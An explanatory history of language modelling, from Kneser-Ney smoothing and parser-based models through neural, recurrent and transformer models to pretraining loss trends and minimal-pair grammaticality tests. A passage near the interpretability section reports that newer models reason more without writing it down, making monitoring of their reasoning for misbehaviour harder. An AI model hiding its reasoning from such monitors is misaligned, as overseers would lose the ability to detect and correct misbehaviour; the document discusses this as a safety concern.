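The n-gram models were improving too. In 1995 Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney published a smoothing method that changed which words receive the probability set aside for unseen pairs. IBM's interpolation favoured common words. Chen and Goodman explain the flaw with the word *Francisco*, which interpolation makes fairly probable after any word if it is common in the corpus, even if it occurs only after *San*. Kneser and Ney counted how many different words come before a word instead of how often it occurs, which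 gives *Francisco* a count of one.

The three-sentence corpus of the five-word language gives these two counts:

| Word | Times it occurs | Different words before it |
|---|---|---|
| the | 5 | 2 (START, *sees*) |
| dog | 3 | 1 |
| cat | 2 | 1 |
| sees | 2 | 2 (*dog*, *cat*) |
| sleeps | 1 | 1 |
| END | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

The method subtracts a fixed discount from the count of every pair in the corpus and divides the freed probability in proportion to the last column. A standard formula sets the discount from the number of pairs that occur once (six here) and twice (two here):

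```
discount          =  6 / (6 + 2×2)            =  0.6
freed after "cat" =  (0.6 + 0.6) / 2          =  0.6
P(sleeps | cat)   =  0.6 × 1/10               =  0.06
P(the | cat)      =  0.6 × 2/10               =  0.12
```

With the earlier interpolation, *the* was five times as likely as *sleeps* after *cat*, although *cat the* is ungrammatical. Now it is only twice as likely, and the probability of *the cat sleeps* rises from 0.0036 to 0.0089. The model has no information about nouns and verbs, but the number of different neighbours a word has predicts new combinations better than its frequency does.

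Earlier comparisons of smoothing methods had usually covered two methods on one or two corpora. Chen and Goodman used four corpora, from telephone conversations to newspapers, and training sets from 100 sentences to about ten million. They had a program search for each method's best settings. Kneser-Ney smoothing and its variants consistently performed best, led by Chen and Goodman's own version, which used separate discounts for sequences that occur once, twice, and three or more times. Choosing a good smoothing method over a mediocre one could lower a recogniser's word error rate by about one percentage point. The treatment of unseen sequences mattered even with a lot of text, because after ten million sentences of training, about 40 percent of a trigram model's uncertainty still came from trigrams missing from the training text.

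### Language models built from parsers

Ciprian Chelba and Jelinek, who had moved to Johns Hopkins University, published the first successful parser-based language model in 1998. In the sentence *the dog near the cats sleeps*, a trigram model predicts the verb from *the cats*. Chelba and Jelinek's model parses from left to right, so by the time it reaches the verb, it has built a partial tree in which *the dog near the cats* is a noun phrase with *dog* as its main word. It predicts the next word from the main words of the latest phrases, so it uses *dog* however many words separate *dog* from the verb.

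The parser can't be sure which partial tree is right, so the model averages over several:

```
P(next word)  =  sum over partial parses of
                 P(parse | words so far) × P(next word | main words in that parse)
```

Suppose, with invented figures, that the parse with *dog* as the latest main word has a probability of 0.8, and one in which *cats* is still the latest main word has 0.2. Suppose also that *sleeps* has a probability of 0.010 after *dog* and 0.001 after *cats*, while *sleep* has 0.001 after *dog* and 0.010 after *cats*. The average, weighted by the probabilities of the parses, is 0.0082 for *sleeps* and 0.0028 for *sleep*, so the correct verb is about three times as probable.

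Goodman reports that Chelba's model had 11 percent lower perplexity than a trigram model, and that a model Charniak built on his parser in 2001 had 24 percent lower perplexity. The reduction from Brian Roark's model, also from 2001, was between those two figures. All three tests used newspaper text.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from sentence structure. Goodman and Chelba tested this by first mixing Chelba's model with a trigram model that had a cache, which raises the probability of words that have occurred recently in the same document. They assumed that a cache and a parser capture unrelated information, and the mixture had an 8.8 percent lower perplexity than the cache model alone. When they instead mixed Chelba's model with an equally good trigram model that used word classes, the gain was only 5.3 percent. Goodman concluded that word classes already supplied roughly 40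 percent of what the parser contributed. This is plausible, since a label such as "noun" is itself a class of words. He admitted that the method was crude, and he viewed the results pessimistically while Chelba viewed them optimistically.

### Why recognisers kept the trigram

Goodman combined Kneser-Ney smoothing, five-word sequences, word classes, a cache and several other techniques, but no parser. On 284 million words of business news, the combination had a perplexity 41 percent lower than that of a trigram model with Katz's smoothing. In speech recognition, where the cache had not helped and was left out, it made only 8.9 percent fewer word errors. A full version would have taken roughly 32 times as much storage as a trigram model. He wrote that trigrams remained standard because "no improvements justify the cost."

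Recognisers could store trigrams compactly and look them up while they searched for the best sentence. A parser-based model had to build partial trees for every candidate, and Charniak's model could not predict words from left to right, so it could only score complete sentences. Such models also needed hand-annotated treebanks for training, while trigram counts needed only raw text.

Goodman also thought that reporting progress as a percentage drop in perplexity exaggerated it. A drop from 100 to 90 is 10 percent, but in bits per word it is only about 2 percent, from 6.64 to 6.49, and he suspected that recognition errors fell in proportion to the bits. He complained that papers on long-distance context seldom compared their models with a well-smoothed five-gram model, the obvious way to use more context. He titled this part of his report "All hope abandon, ye who enter here" and recommended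 it to graduate students considering the subject.

### More text

Goodman guessed that more training text alone could probably match many of the improvements he had surveyed. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google tested this at a scale few others could reach, with n-gram models for translation trained on up to two trillion words and containing up to 300 billion different sequences. They simplified the smoothing to make this possible, using a method they called "stupid backoff". If a five-word sequence occurs in the text, the model uses its relative frequency. If not, it drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by 0.4. The scores no longer add up to one, so they aren't strictly probabilities, but a translation program only has to compare candidates.

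The crude method came close to Kneser-Ney smoothing as the training text grew, and translations kept improving with the size of the model, up to the largest size the team tried. The team measured translation quality with BLEU, an automatic score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with human ones. Philip Resnik, a former intern in IBM's group, moderated the discussion after Brown and Mercer's talk in 2013. He said it was depressing to work on an idea for a year and then get a bigger gain in BLEU by doubling the language model's training text.

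### Hand-built grammars with learned ranking

Some researchers still wrote grammars by hand because they wanted to know who did what to whom in a sentence, which a five-gram model doesn't show. The developers of the English Resource Grammar kept extending it. In 2002 Stefan Riezler and colleagues applied a hand-written lexical-functional grammar of English to text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

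They dealt separately with the two failures Marcus had described. When the grammar had no complete parse for a sentence, the system pieced together partial ones, so every sentence got an analysis. When it had many parses, a statistical model chose among them. The Penn Treebank's brackets contain less detail than this grammar's parses, so the team trained the model to prefer parses that agreed with the brackets, much as IBM had done with Ezra Black's grammar. In identifying relations such as subject and object, the system had a combined precision and recall score of 79 percent on sentences from the *Journal* and 76 percent on sentences from the Brown Corpus. People still wrote the grammar, but they no longer had to write rules for choosing among its parses.

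### Words as lists of numbers

N-gram models also treat words as unrelated symbols, a weakness that counting more text does not fix. If *dog sleeps* occurs a thousand times in a corpus, the estimate for *cat sleeps* rises only because *sleeps* has become more common. The hidden classes that Pereira used on Chomsky's two sentences were one way around this. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) went further and represented each word by a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The model computes probabilities with a neural network instead of looking them up in a table of counts. The network is a series of weighted sums and simple functions whose weights also come from training.

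Their network for Associated Press news had a vocabulary of 17,964 words and predicted each word from the previous five, in four steps:

1. Look up the vector of each of the five words, 100 numbers apiece, and join them into one list, x, of 500 numbers.
2. Compute 60 different weighted sums of these 500 numbers, add a constant to each, and squeeze each result into the range from −1 to 1 with a function called tanh. These 60 values are the hidden layer.
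3. Compute a score for every word in the vocabulary from the hidden layer and, directly, from x.
4. Raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to one. This step is called softmax.

In symbols:

```
score    =  b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

P(word)  =  e^(score of word) / sum of e^(score) over the vocabulary
```

The letters b, W, U, d and H stand for the network's weights and constants. Together with the word vectors, they make up its parameters:

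| Part of the network | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 17,964 × 100 | 1,796,400 |
| Hidden layer (H and d) | 60 × 501 | 30,060 |
| Hidden layer to scores (U) | 17,964 × 60 | 1,077,840 |
| x directly to scores (W) | 17,964 × 500 | 8,982,000 |
| One constant per word (b) | 17,964 | 17,964 |
| Total | | 11,904,264 |

Every sequence in the training text helped set parameters that the network also used for other sequences, and this was its important difference from an n-gram model. The network did not save much storage. A trigram table for the same vocabulary would have 17,964³ cells, about 5.8 trillion, and a table of six-word sequences would have more than 10²⁵, but an n-gram model stores only the sequences that occur, and the training text had just 14 million words.

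### How "dog sleeps" helps "cat sleeps"

A much smaller network shows this sharing. Its input is one previous word and it has no hidden layer, so the score for each possible next word is a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous word's vector. Its vocabulary is the six symbols of the five-word language. *Dog* has the vector (1.0, 0.2) and *cat* has a similar one, (0.9, 0.3). *The* has a very different vector, (−0.8, 0.5). All the weights start at zero, so at first each symbol has a probability of 1/6, or about 0.17, after any word.

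Then the network gets a single training example, *dog sleeps*. Training raises the weights for *sleeps* in proportion to *dog*'s vector and lowers the weights for the other symbols. With a large training step, the probability of *sleeps* changes as follows:

| Previous word | Before | After one example of *dog sleeps* |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| cat | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| the | 0.17 | 0.09 |

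The example raises the probability of *cat sleeps* almost as much as that of *dog sleeps*, because their vectors are almost the same, and it lowers the probability of the ungrammatical *the sleeps*. A bigram table would still have a zero for *cat sleeps*. In a real network the vectors start out random and also change during training, so *cat* and *dog* become similar only after the network has processed many sentences in which they have similar neighbours. In a longer example from Bengio and colleagues, a single occurrence of *The cat is walking in the bedroom* also makes *A dog was running in a room* more probable, along with all the sentences that mix words from the two.

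### The network's scores

These were the perplexities on new text in 2003:

| | Brown Corpus | Associated Press |
|---|---|---|
| Words of training text | 800,000 | 14 million |
| Interpolated trigram | 336 | 132 |
| Best Kneser-Ney model | 321 | 117 |
| Best n-gram model with word classes | 312 | no gain |
| Neural network mixed with the trigram | 252 | 109 |

The network's perplexity was 19 percent below that of the best n-gram model on the small corpus, but only 7 percent below on the larger one, where counts are more reliable. Without the trigram, its perplexity on the Brown Corpus was 276, still lower than that of any n-gram model.

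Goodman had tested an earlier version on the same text. The best network, mixed with a trigram model, reached a perplexity of 258, and an elaborate n-gram model with word classes reached 255, so the network did not yet have a clear lead. Goodman was still impressed, because the trigram model in the mixture was weak, with a perplexity of 348, and a better one would have improved the result.

The main obstacle was computing time. An n-gram model can look up the probability of one word, but the network has to score all 17,964 words in its vocabulary to compute the probability of any one. Bengio and colleagues estimated that this step took 99.7 percent of the arithmetic. Five passes over the Associated Press text took about three weeks on 40 processors, while Google was about to count a trillion words.

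### A network without a fixed window

Bengio's network still used a fixed number of preceding words. In 2010 Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, removed that limit by feeding the hidden layer back into the network at the next word:

```
new state     =  squeeze(A × current word + B × previous state)
P(next word)  =  softmax(C × new state)
```

The state is a list of 30 to 500 numbers, and A, B and C are tables of weights. Each state depends on the one before, so every earlier word can affect the prediction, and nobody has to choose how many words of context to use. The researchers trained the networks on 6.4 million words of newspaper text, then used them to choose among a speech recogniser's 100 best transcriptions of each sentence read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*.

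| Model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney five-gram | 221 | 13.5% |
| One network | 171 | 12.5% |
| The same network mixed with the five-gram | 152 | 12.1% |
| Three networks mixed with the five-gram | 143 | 11.3% |
| The same mixture, with the networks still training during the test | 121 | 11.1% |

The last row slightly overstates the networks' advantage, because a network that keeps training during the test raises the probability of recent words, as a cache does, and the five-gram model had no cache. But the mixture in the row above cut perplexity by 35 percent, a larger reduction than Charniak's parser had achieved over a trigram model.

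The group also challenged the belief that more data was all anyone needed. On recordings of meetings, an n-gram model built from more than 1.3 billion words had a word error rate of 24.1 percent. A network trained on only 5.4 million words got 24.2 percent by itself, and a mixture of three networks with the large n-gram model got 22.8 percent. The 5.4 million words were transcripts of meetings and telephone calls, so they suited the test better than most of the larger collection. However, an n-gram model trained on the same transcripts got 25.7 percent, so the networks made better use of the same text. The group didn't train the networks on more text because training was slow.

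Mikolov's network uses no parse trees, parts of speech or word forms. Mikolov and colleagues regarded such built-in assumptions about language as a limitation of earlier models and thought their own would suit any language. They thought distant context remained a problem, because a cache still improved the network. *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, a later paper by Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues, compared models based on neural networks, a parser, word classes and caches, and found that a mixture of all of them did significantly better than any single one.

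Trees have since returned to language modelling with little input from linguists. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built an n-gram model that merges neighbouring words, then neighbouring groups, up a tree. It learns from text how to represent each merged group and uses no grammatical categories. On a corpus of simple computer-written stories, it beat the other n-gram methods they tested, but it fell behind deep transformers, the networks behind today's language models, at windows longer than about eight words or word pieces.

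### The decision trees that IBM had expected

When Brown and Mercer spoke in 2013, they had been out of the field for twenty years. At IBM they had thought the way forward was to "divide the past more deftly with decision trees", the method that SPATTER used for parsing. They were surprised to find so little about decision trees in a current textbook on statistical translation, and to hear that Google used five-grams. According to Jelinek, IBM's decision trees improved on trigrams, but not by enough to justify the complication once so much text was available on the Internet.

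Brown still thought that counting 20-word sequences by brute force would fail even with billions of documents, and that "something more clever" was needed. Recurrent networks were already an alternative to counting longer sequences. Like a decision tree, a recurrent network must learn from the training text which parts of the past matter. But a tree splits its examples at every question, leaving fewer for each branch to learn from, while the network adjusts the same weights on every word of the corpus.

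## 2013–2026: What large neural models kept and gave up

A recurrent network like Mikolov's has to fit everything it keeps from a text into one list of a few hundred numbers. It also has to process the text in order, because each state depends on the one before, so extra processors do little to speed it up. In 2017 a team at Google removed both limits with the transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need*. Nearly all the large language models of 2026 are transformers or close relatives.

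### Attention

For each prediction, a transformer computes how much every earlier word should count, a process called attention. It computes two shorter lists of numbers, a key and a value, from the vector for each word so far. It also computes a list called a query for the current position. Training sets all the weights in these computations.

```
score of word i   =  query × key of word i, number by number, added up
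weight of word i  =  e^(score of word i) / sum of e^(score) over all words
result            =  sum of (weight of word i × value of word i)
```

Suppose the text so far is *the dog near the cats* and the next word should be *sleeps*. The scores in this example are invented, and each value is a single number, +1 for a singular noun and −1 for a plural one.

| Word | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
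| the | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| dog | 3 | 0.78 | +1 |
| near | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| cats | 1 | 0.11 | −1 |

The result is 0.78 − 0.11 = 0.67, which indicates a singular verb. Adding *behind the dogs* would change the result little as long as *dog* kept the highest score, because the formula does not depend on distance. A definite clause grammar guarantees the right verb, but the transformer has only learned weights that usually give *dog* a high score.

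A real transformer does many such computations side by side in each of dozens of layers, and each layer works on the results of the one below. The last step is a softmax over the vocabulary, as in Bengio's network. The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Any string can be spelled out in tokens, so a transformer doesn't have the missing words that raised Tangora's error rate.

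Neural models could also use much more context. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the practical limit for counting word sequences at four or five words. OpenAI's GPT-2 used up to 1,024 tokens in 2019, and by 2024 Google had a model that could use a million, the length of several novels.

### The same task and the same score

Transformers replaced the table of counts, but the way their developers train and test them would be familiar to IBM's speech group.

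| | Katz at IBM, 1987 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | predict a word from the two before it | predict a token from all the text before it |
| Training material | 750,000 words of office letters | a very large corpus |
| Test material | 100 other sentences | code held out from OpenAI's own codebase |
| Score | perplexity | the logarithm of perplexity |

Neither kind of model needs an annotator for this, because the next word in the text is the correct answer. Developers call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that most other techniques in modern AI only harness what pretraining produces. He describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

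The equivalence between prediction and compression goes back to Shannon. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token with a probability of ½ takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Anyone with a copy of the model can decode the result, and that copy plays the role of the identical twin in Shannon's guessing experiment.

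Developers usually report the average of these quantities as the loss, with the natural logarithm in place of log₂. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the recipe: look up the probability the model gave each correct next token, take its negative natural logarithm, and average. For *the dog sees the cat*, the raw bigram model's six probabilities were 1, 3/5, 1/3, 1, 2/5 and 1/2:

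```
loss        =  (0 + 0.51 + 1.10 + 0 + 0.92 + 0.69) / 6  =  0.54
perplexity  =  e^0.54  =  1.7
```

This is the same perplexity as before. Dividing the loss by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives bits.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The last two columns follow from them.

| Base model | Loss | Bits per token | Perplexity |
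|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.48 |
| A model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | 1.97–2.01 |

In the last row, the model's uncertainty about each token would equal that of a coin toss. These numbers cannot be compared with Tangora's 250, because code is more repetitive than office letters and a token is often shorter than a word.

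In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

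OpenAI's products improved greatly during the slow stretch. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, so most of the progress in between must have come from training after pretraining. He also mentions that part of the flat stretch could come from a change in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI made with GPT-4o. If the same passage becomes 225 tokens instead of 250, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the passage equally well has an 11 percent higher loss per token. Mowshowitz doubts, however, that the overall shape of the graph is an artifact.

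Vladimir Ivanov measured how much models whose weights anyone can download improve in ways the loss doesn't capture. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) uses an index that combines many benchmarks to compare reasoning models whose base models have equal perplexity. Among these, newer models still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent of that rate.

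Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how far the loss can fall, since text has some uncertainty that no model can remove. Shannon tried to measure this uncertainty in 1951, and Das and colleagues have more recently estimated it for short contexts. They found that large neural models of several different designs reached nearly the same loss on computer-written children's stories at each context length up to 32 tokens, which suggests that the models were close to the true entropy.

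Unlike the shared tests of the 1990s, OpenAI's test uses material that outsiders don't have. They can follow the trend from one OpenAI model to the next, but they cannot check it or put a competitor's model on the same graph.

### From a part of the recogniser to a general system

IBM's trigram model only scored candidate translations that another model had proposed. A large neural model can translate on its own by continuing a text. In 2019 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-2 a few pairs in the form *English sentence = French sentence*, followed by an unfinished pair, and took its continuation as the translation. The noisy channel needed separate estimates of P(F | E) and P(E), but GPT-2 computed the probability of the translation directly. It translated badly, with a BLEU score of 11.5 from French into English. A year later GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters,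 scored 39.2 on the same test.

A base model continues a question as a web page might, perhaps with more questions. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how to turn one into an assistant, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model trained on them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict their rankings.
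3. Further training adjusted the model to produce answers that the second network scored highly.

People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with these steps to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained without them. The method also changed what the output probabilities mean. A base model's probabilities estimate how often a string would occur in text like its corpus, as the bigram table's did. After the third step, the model's probabilities also depend on which answers the contractors preferred.

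### N-grams inside transformers

Neural models have no table of counts, but something like its contents reappears during training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied 1,418 snapshots of neural models saved at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, and the rest used two newer designs that, like Mikolov's network, carry a state from word to word.

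The researchers collected words from web sentences, excluding sentences from the models' training text. For about 78,000 of these words, they compared each snapshot's probability with one calculated from counts in that model's own corpus. They counted sequences of one to five words and used Google's stupid backoff for sequences that didn't appear in the corpus.

In all the models, predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then trigram probabilities, and so on up to five-word sequences. As the predictions moved closer to the probabilities for longer sequences, they moved away from those for shorter ones, and they moved further away in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

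Michaelov and colleagues then predicted each snapshot's probabilities from three numbers: the word's frequency, its five-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. These explained the most variation early in training, when frequency had its greatest influence and the network had learned little about context. At that peak they explained 86 to 98 percent, depending on the model. The share then fell sharply, most of all in the largest models, but never below half.

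*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a possible reason for the stages. It analyses simplified transformers on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Solutions that use too short a context are near-stationary points, where small changes to the weights barely improve the predictions, so training can linger there before the model learns the longer pattern.

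According to Michaelov and colleagues, Voita and others found neurons in language models that respond only to particular n-grams, and found more of them in larger models. Chang and Bergen found small parts of transformers that act as a bigram table. These persist throughout training, though they become less distinct. Transformers also develop components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word in the same text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. After *the dog sees the cat. The dog*, such a component makes *sees* more probable. Goodman's cache did something similar for single words.

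Nguyen showed in 2024 that n-gram rules could reproduce a transformer's top prediction 68 to 79 percent of the time. This is only a limited explanation of the predictions, because Nguyen had to find the best rule separately for each one. Nobody could tell in advance which rule the transformer would match.

The n-gram description is least accurate where the models are most useful. The largest models in Michaelov and colleagues' study improved on standard benchmarks over the same period that the three numbers came to explain their predictions less well. The study covered only models of up to 12 billion parameters and sequences of up to five words, so the description probably fits today's much larger models even less well.

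Memorized n-grams sometimes lead models to the wrong output. McKenzie and colleagues collected such cases in 2023. In one, the model is asked to end a quotation with *heavy* and given the opening *Absence makes the heart grow*. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending, *fonder*, despite the instruction.

Resembling an n-gram model is an advantage in one task, predicting how long people's eyes rest on each word. Psychologists use language models for this because surprising words take longer to read. The best language models have become worse at it than weaker ones. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that the neural models whose probabilities were closest to those of n-gram models matched eye-tracking records best. The result suggests that short-range statistics play some part in how people process sentences.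 It doesn't contradict Chomsky's denial that word statistics describe what speakers know, because it concerns how quickly people read.

### Rules, counts and weights

When a hand-built grammar rejects a good sentence, its developers can find the missing entry or rule and add it. A count in a statistical model is almost as easy to trace back to the training text. IBM's group could explain its translation model's odd pairing of *hear* with *bravo* by checking Hansard, the parliamentary record it was trained on.

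Each training example changes weights that a neural network also uses for other words, as *dog sleeps* did for *cat* in the small network of the previous section. This sharing lets the network generalise, but it also means that no weight stands for one fact, so the network has no entry to look up. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. In introducing its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it surprising about large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

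People could read the parts of the older systems but still could not easily predict how a whole system would behave. When a grammarian found a wrong parse, though, they could work out which rules had produced it.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to recover something comparable to the explicit rules of a hand-built grammar, by breaking networks into understandable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a network's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team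 had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a problem no n-gram model could have had. Current models write out steps of reasoning before they answer, and developers read these for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even this indirect evidence is therefore getting weaker, which makes methods that examine the network itself more urgent.

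### The bitter lesson

In 2019 Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps for a while but then holds back progress. In his view, general methods that can use ever more computing, namely search and learning, work better in the long run. His examples were chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition. He found the lesson bitter because researchers want the opposite to be true.

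Harpy won the speech competition that ARPA sponsored in the 1970s. It used a hand-written grammar and lacked the probabilities of Dragon, the system that used a hidden Markov model. Sutton wrongly cited the competition as a win for statistical methods based on hidden Markov models over methods based on human knowledge. The result supports him only in that Harpy relied heavily on search, one of his two general methods.

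His account fits the evidence better over a longer period. Phoneticians' descriptions of words, refined smoothing and parser-based language models all helped at first, but each was later replaced by a method that used less expert knowledge and more data or computing.

The essay says little about the data, though. People's work also went into the tags in the Brown Corpus, the parses in the Penn Treebank, the translations in Hansard and the typed depositions.

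The choice of text mattered as well as the amount. Mikolov's networks did well on meetings partly because they were trained on transcripts that suited the test. Knowledge of grammar also still helped. Charniak's parser gained most from two facts about each phrase that a linguist could have identified without a computer.

For syntax, annotation was largely a temporary aid, as a defender of Sutton could argue, since transformers learn from raw text and seldom need a treebank. But annotators returned in 2022 to write and rank answers. Computing power also doesn't explain the timing, either in 1988 or in the OpenAI figures, where loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. When loss did fall quickly, METR's researchers noted that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing and data, would have suggested a slowdown. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz attributes much of the recent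 acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing, which means better methods as well as more machines.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. People designed the first layers of image-recognition networks so that the networks could recognize an object anywhere in the picture, and people collected and labelled the training images. Attention is similar, since someone had to come up with the idea of relating every word to every other. Brooks also wanted the comparison to include the cost of the computing and data.

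Sutton has since questioned whether large language models are an example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they use massive computing but also build in a great deal of human knowledge through text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

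## 2016–2026: Whether a model's probabilities track grammaticality

Chomsky argued in 1957 that no statistical model could separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. For decades, critics replied with arguments and small calculations, such as Pereira's for "colorless green ideas". When neural networks became the best language models, researchers could test the claim on thousands of sentences.

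### Minimal pairs

The standard test uses minimal pairs, two nearly identical sentences of which one is grammatical and the other is not:

- *The dog near the cats sleeps.*
- *The dog near the cats sleep.*

The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the whole grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one. Both sentences have the same length and almost the same words, so length and word frequency mostly cancel out.

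Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg used sentences like these in 2016 to test recurrent networks on subject-verb agreement. In 2020 Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP, a benchmark of about 67,000 English sentence pairs that a program generated from templates. The models scored in those years are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method.

It isn't obvious why the method should work. If probability and grammaticality are different things, a higher probability might reflect something other than grammar.

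### The moon and the moons

Hu and colleagues worked out when the comparison is valid. They assume that a writer first chooses a message and then puts it into words, either correctly or with a mistake. The probability of a string adds up all the ways it could have come about:

```
P(string)  =  sum over messages m, and over g = correct or mistaken, of
              P(m) × P(g | m) × P(string | m, g)
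```

They also assume that each message has exactly one correct wording, that mistakes are rare, and that an ungrammatical string is usually one mistake away from the correct wording of a likely message. The formula then reduces to two approximations, in which ε is the chance of a mistake and K is the number of different mistakes a writer could make:

```
P(grammatical string)    ≈  P(its message)
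P(ungrammatical string)  ≈  P(messages one mistake away) × ε / K
```

Their example combines *the* or *a*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges*. Only three of the eight strings are grammatical: *The moon emerges*, *A moon emerges* and *The moons emerge*. People seldom write about several moons. Suppose, with invented figures, that the message about one moon has a probability of one in a million and the message about several moons one in ten billion. If writers make a mistake 1 percent of the time and ten mistakes are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/1,000.

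| String | Where it comes from | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | message about one moon | 1 in a million |
| The moon emerge | the same message with a mistake | 1 in a billion |
| The moons emerge | message about several moons | 1 in 10 billion |

In the last row, the ungrammatical string is ten times as probable as the grammatical one. GPT-2 ranks these two strings in the same order and assigns *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*. But *The moon emerges* and *The moon emerge* express the same message, so the difference in their probabilities comes only from the grammatical error.

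A pair is therefore a fair test only if the bad sentence is probably a garbled version of the good one. Hu and colleagues give *Cordelia went to the store herself* and *He went to the store herself* as an unfair pair. A model might prefer the second because *he* is far more common than *Cordelia*, even if it had learned how *herself* works.

### 280,000 pairs

The framework makes three predictions:

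1. Across many minimal pairs, the probabilities of the good and the bad sentence should rise and fall together, since both depend on the same message.
2. The difference between the two probabilities should be larger for pairs in which people find the bad sentence much worse.
3. When the sentences are no longer in pairs, probability should do a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical ones.

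Hu and colleagues tested these on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For English they used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and for Chinese, two models trained on Chinese text.

The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated in both languages. If probability depended on grammaticality alone, all the ungrammatical sentences would have had about the same very low probability. The correlation generally weakened as the two sentences became less similar in meaning, which the researchers measured with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.

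To test the second prediction, they used people's existing ratings of single sentences on a seven-point scale. Within each pair, the difference in ratings correlated with the difference in log probability. In English the match was again worse for pairs that differed more in meaning. This was not so in Chinese, perhaps because the Chinese pairs varied less in this respect or because the Chinese models were poorer.

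To test the third prediction, they pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences and calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They tried raw probability and four adjusted scores, some of which correct for sentence length or for how common the words are. The area never exceeded 0.75 for any score with either model, yet the same models picked the grammatical sentence in about 80 percent of the minimal pairs.

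The invented figures show why the pooled test is harder. A mistake lowers a sentence's probability by a factor of 1,000, so a grammatical sentence gets a lower probability than an ungrammatical one if its message is more than 1,000 times less probable. Messages often differ by more than that. A model with a perplexity of 100 lowers a sentence's probability by a factor of about 100 for each extra word, so two extra words lower it more than a mistake does. Correcting for length helps, but uncommon names and topics still affect the probability.

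Hu and colleagues accept Chomsky's prediction that ranking strings by probability would mix grammatical and ungrammatical ones. In their account, the ranking depends mostly on how likely people are to express each message, and less on grammar. Unlike Chomsky, they conclude that probabilities can still show what a model has learned about grammar if researchers compare sentences with the same message, because grammar still makes their probabilities differ.

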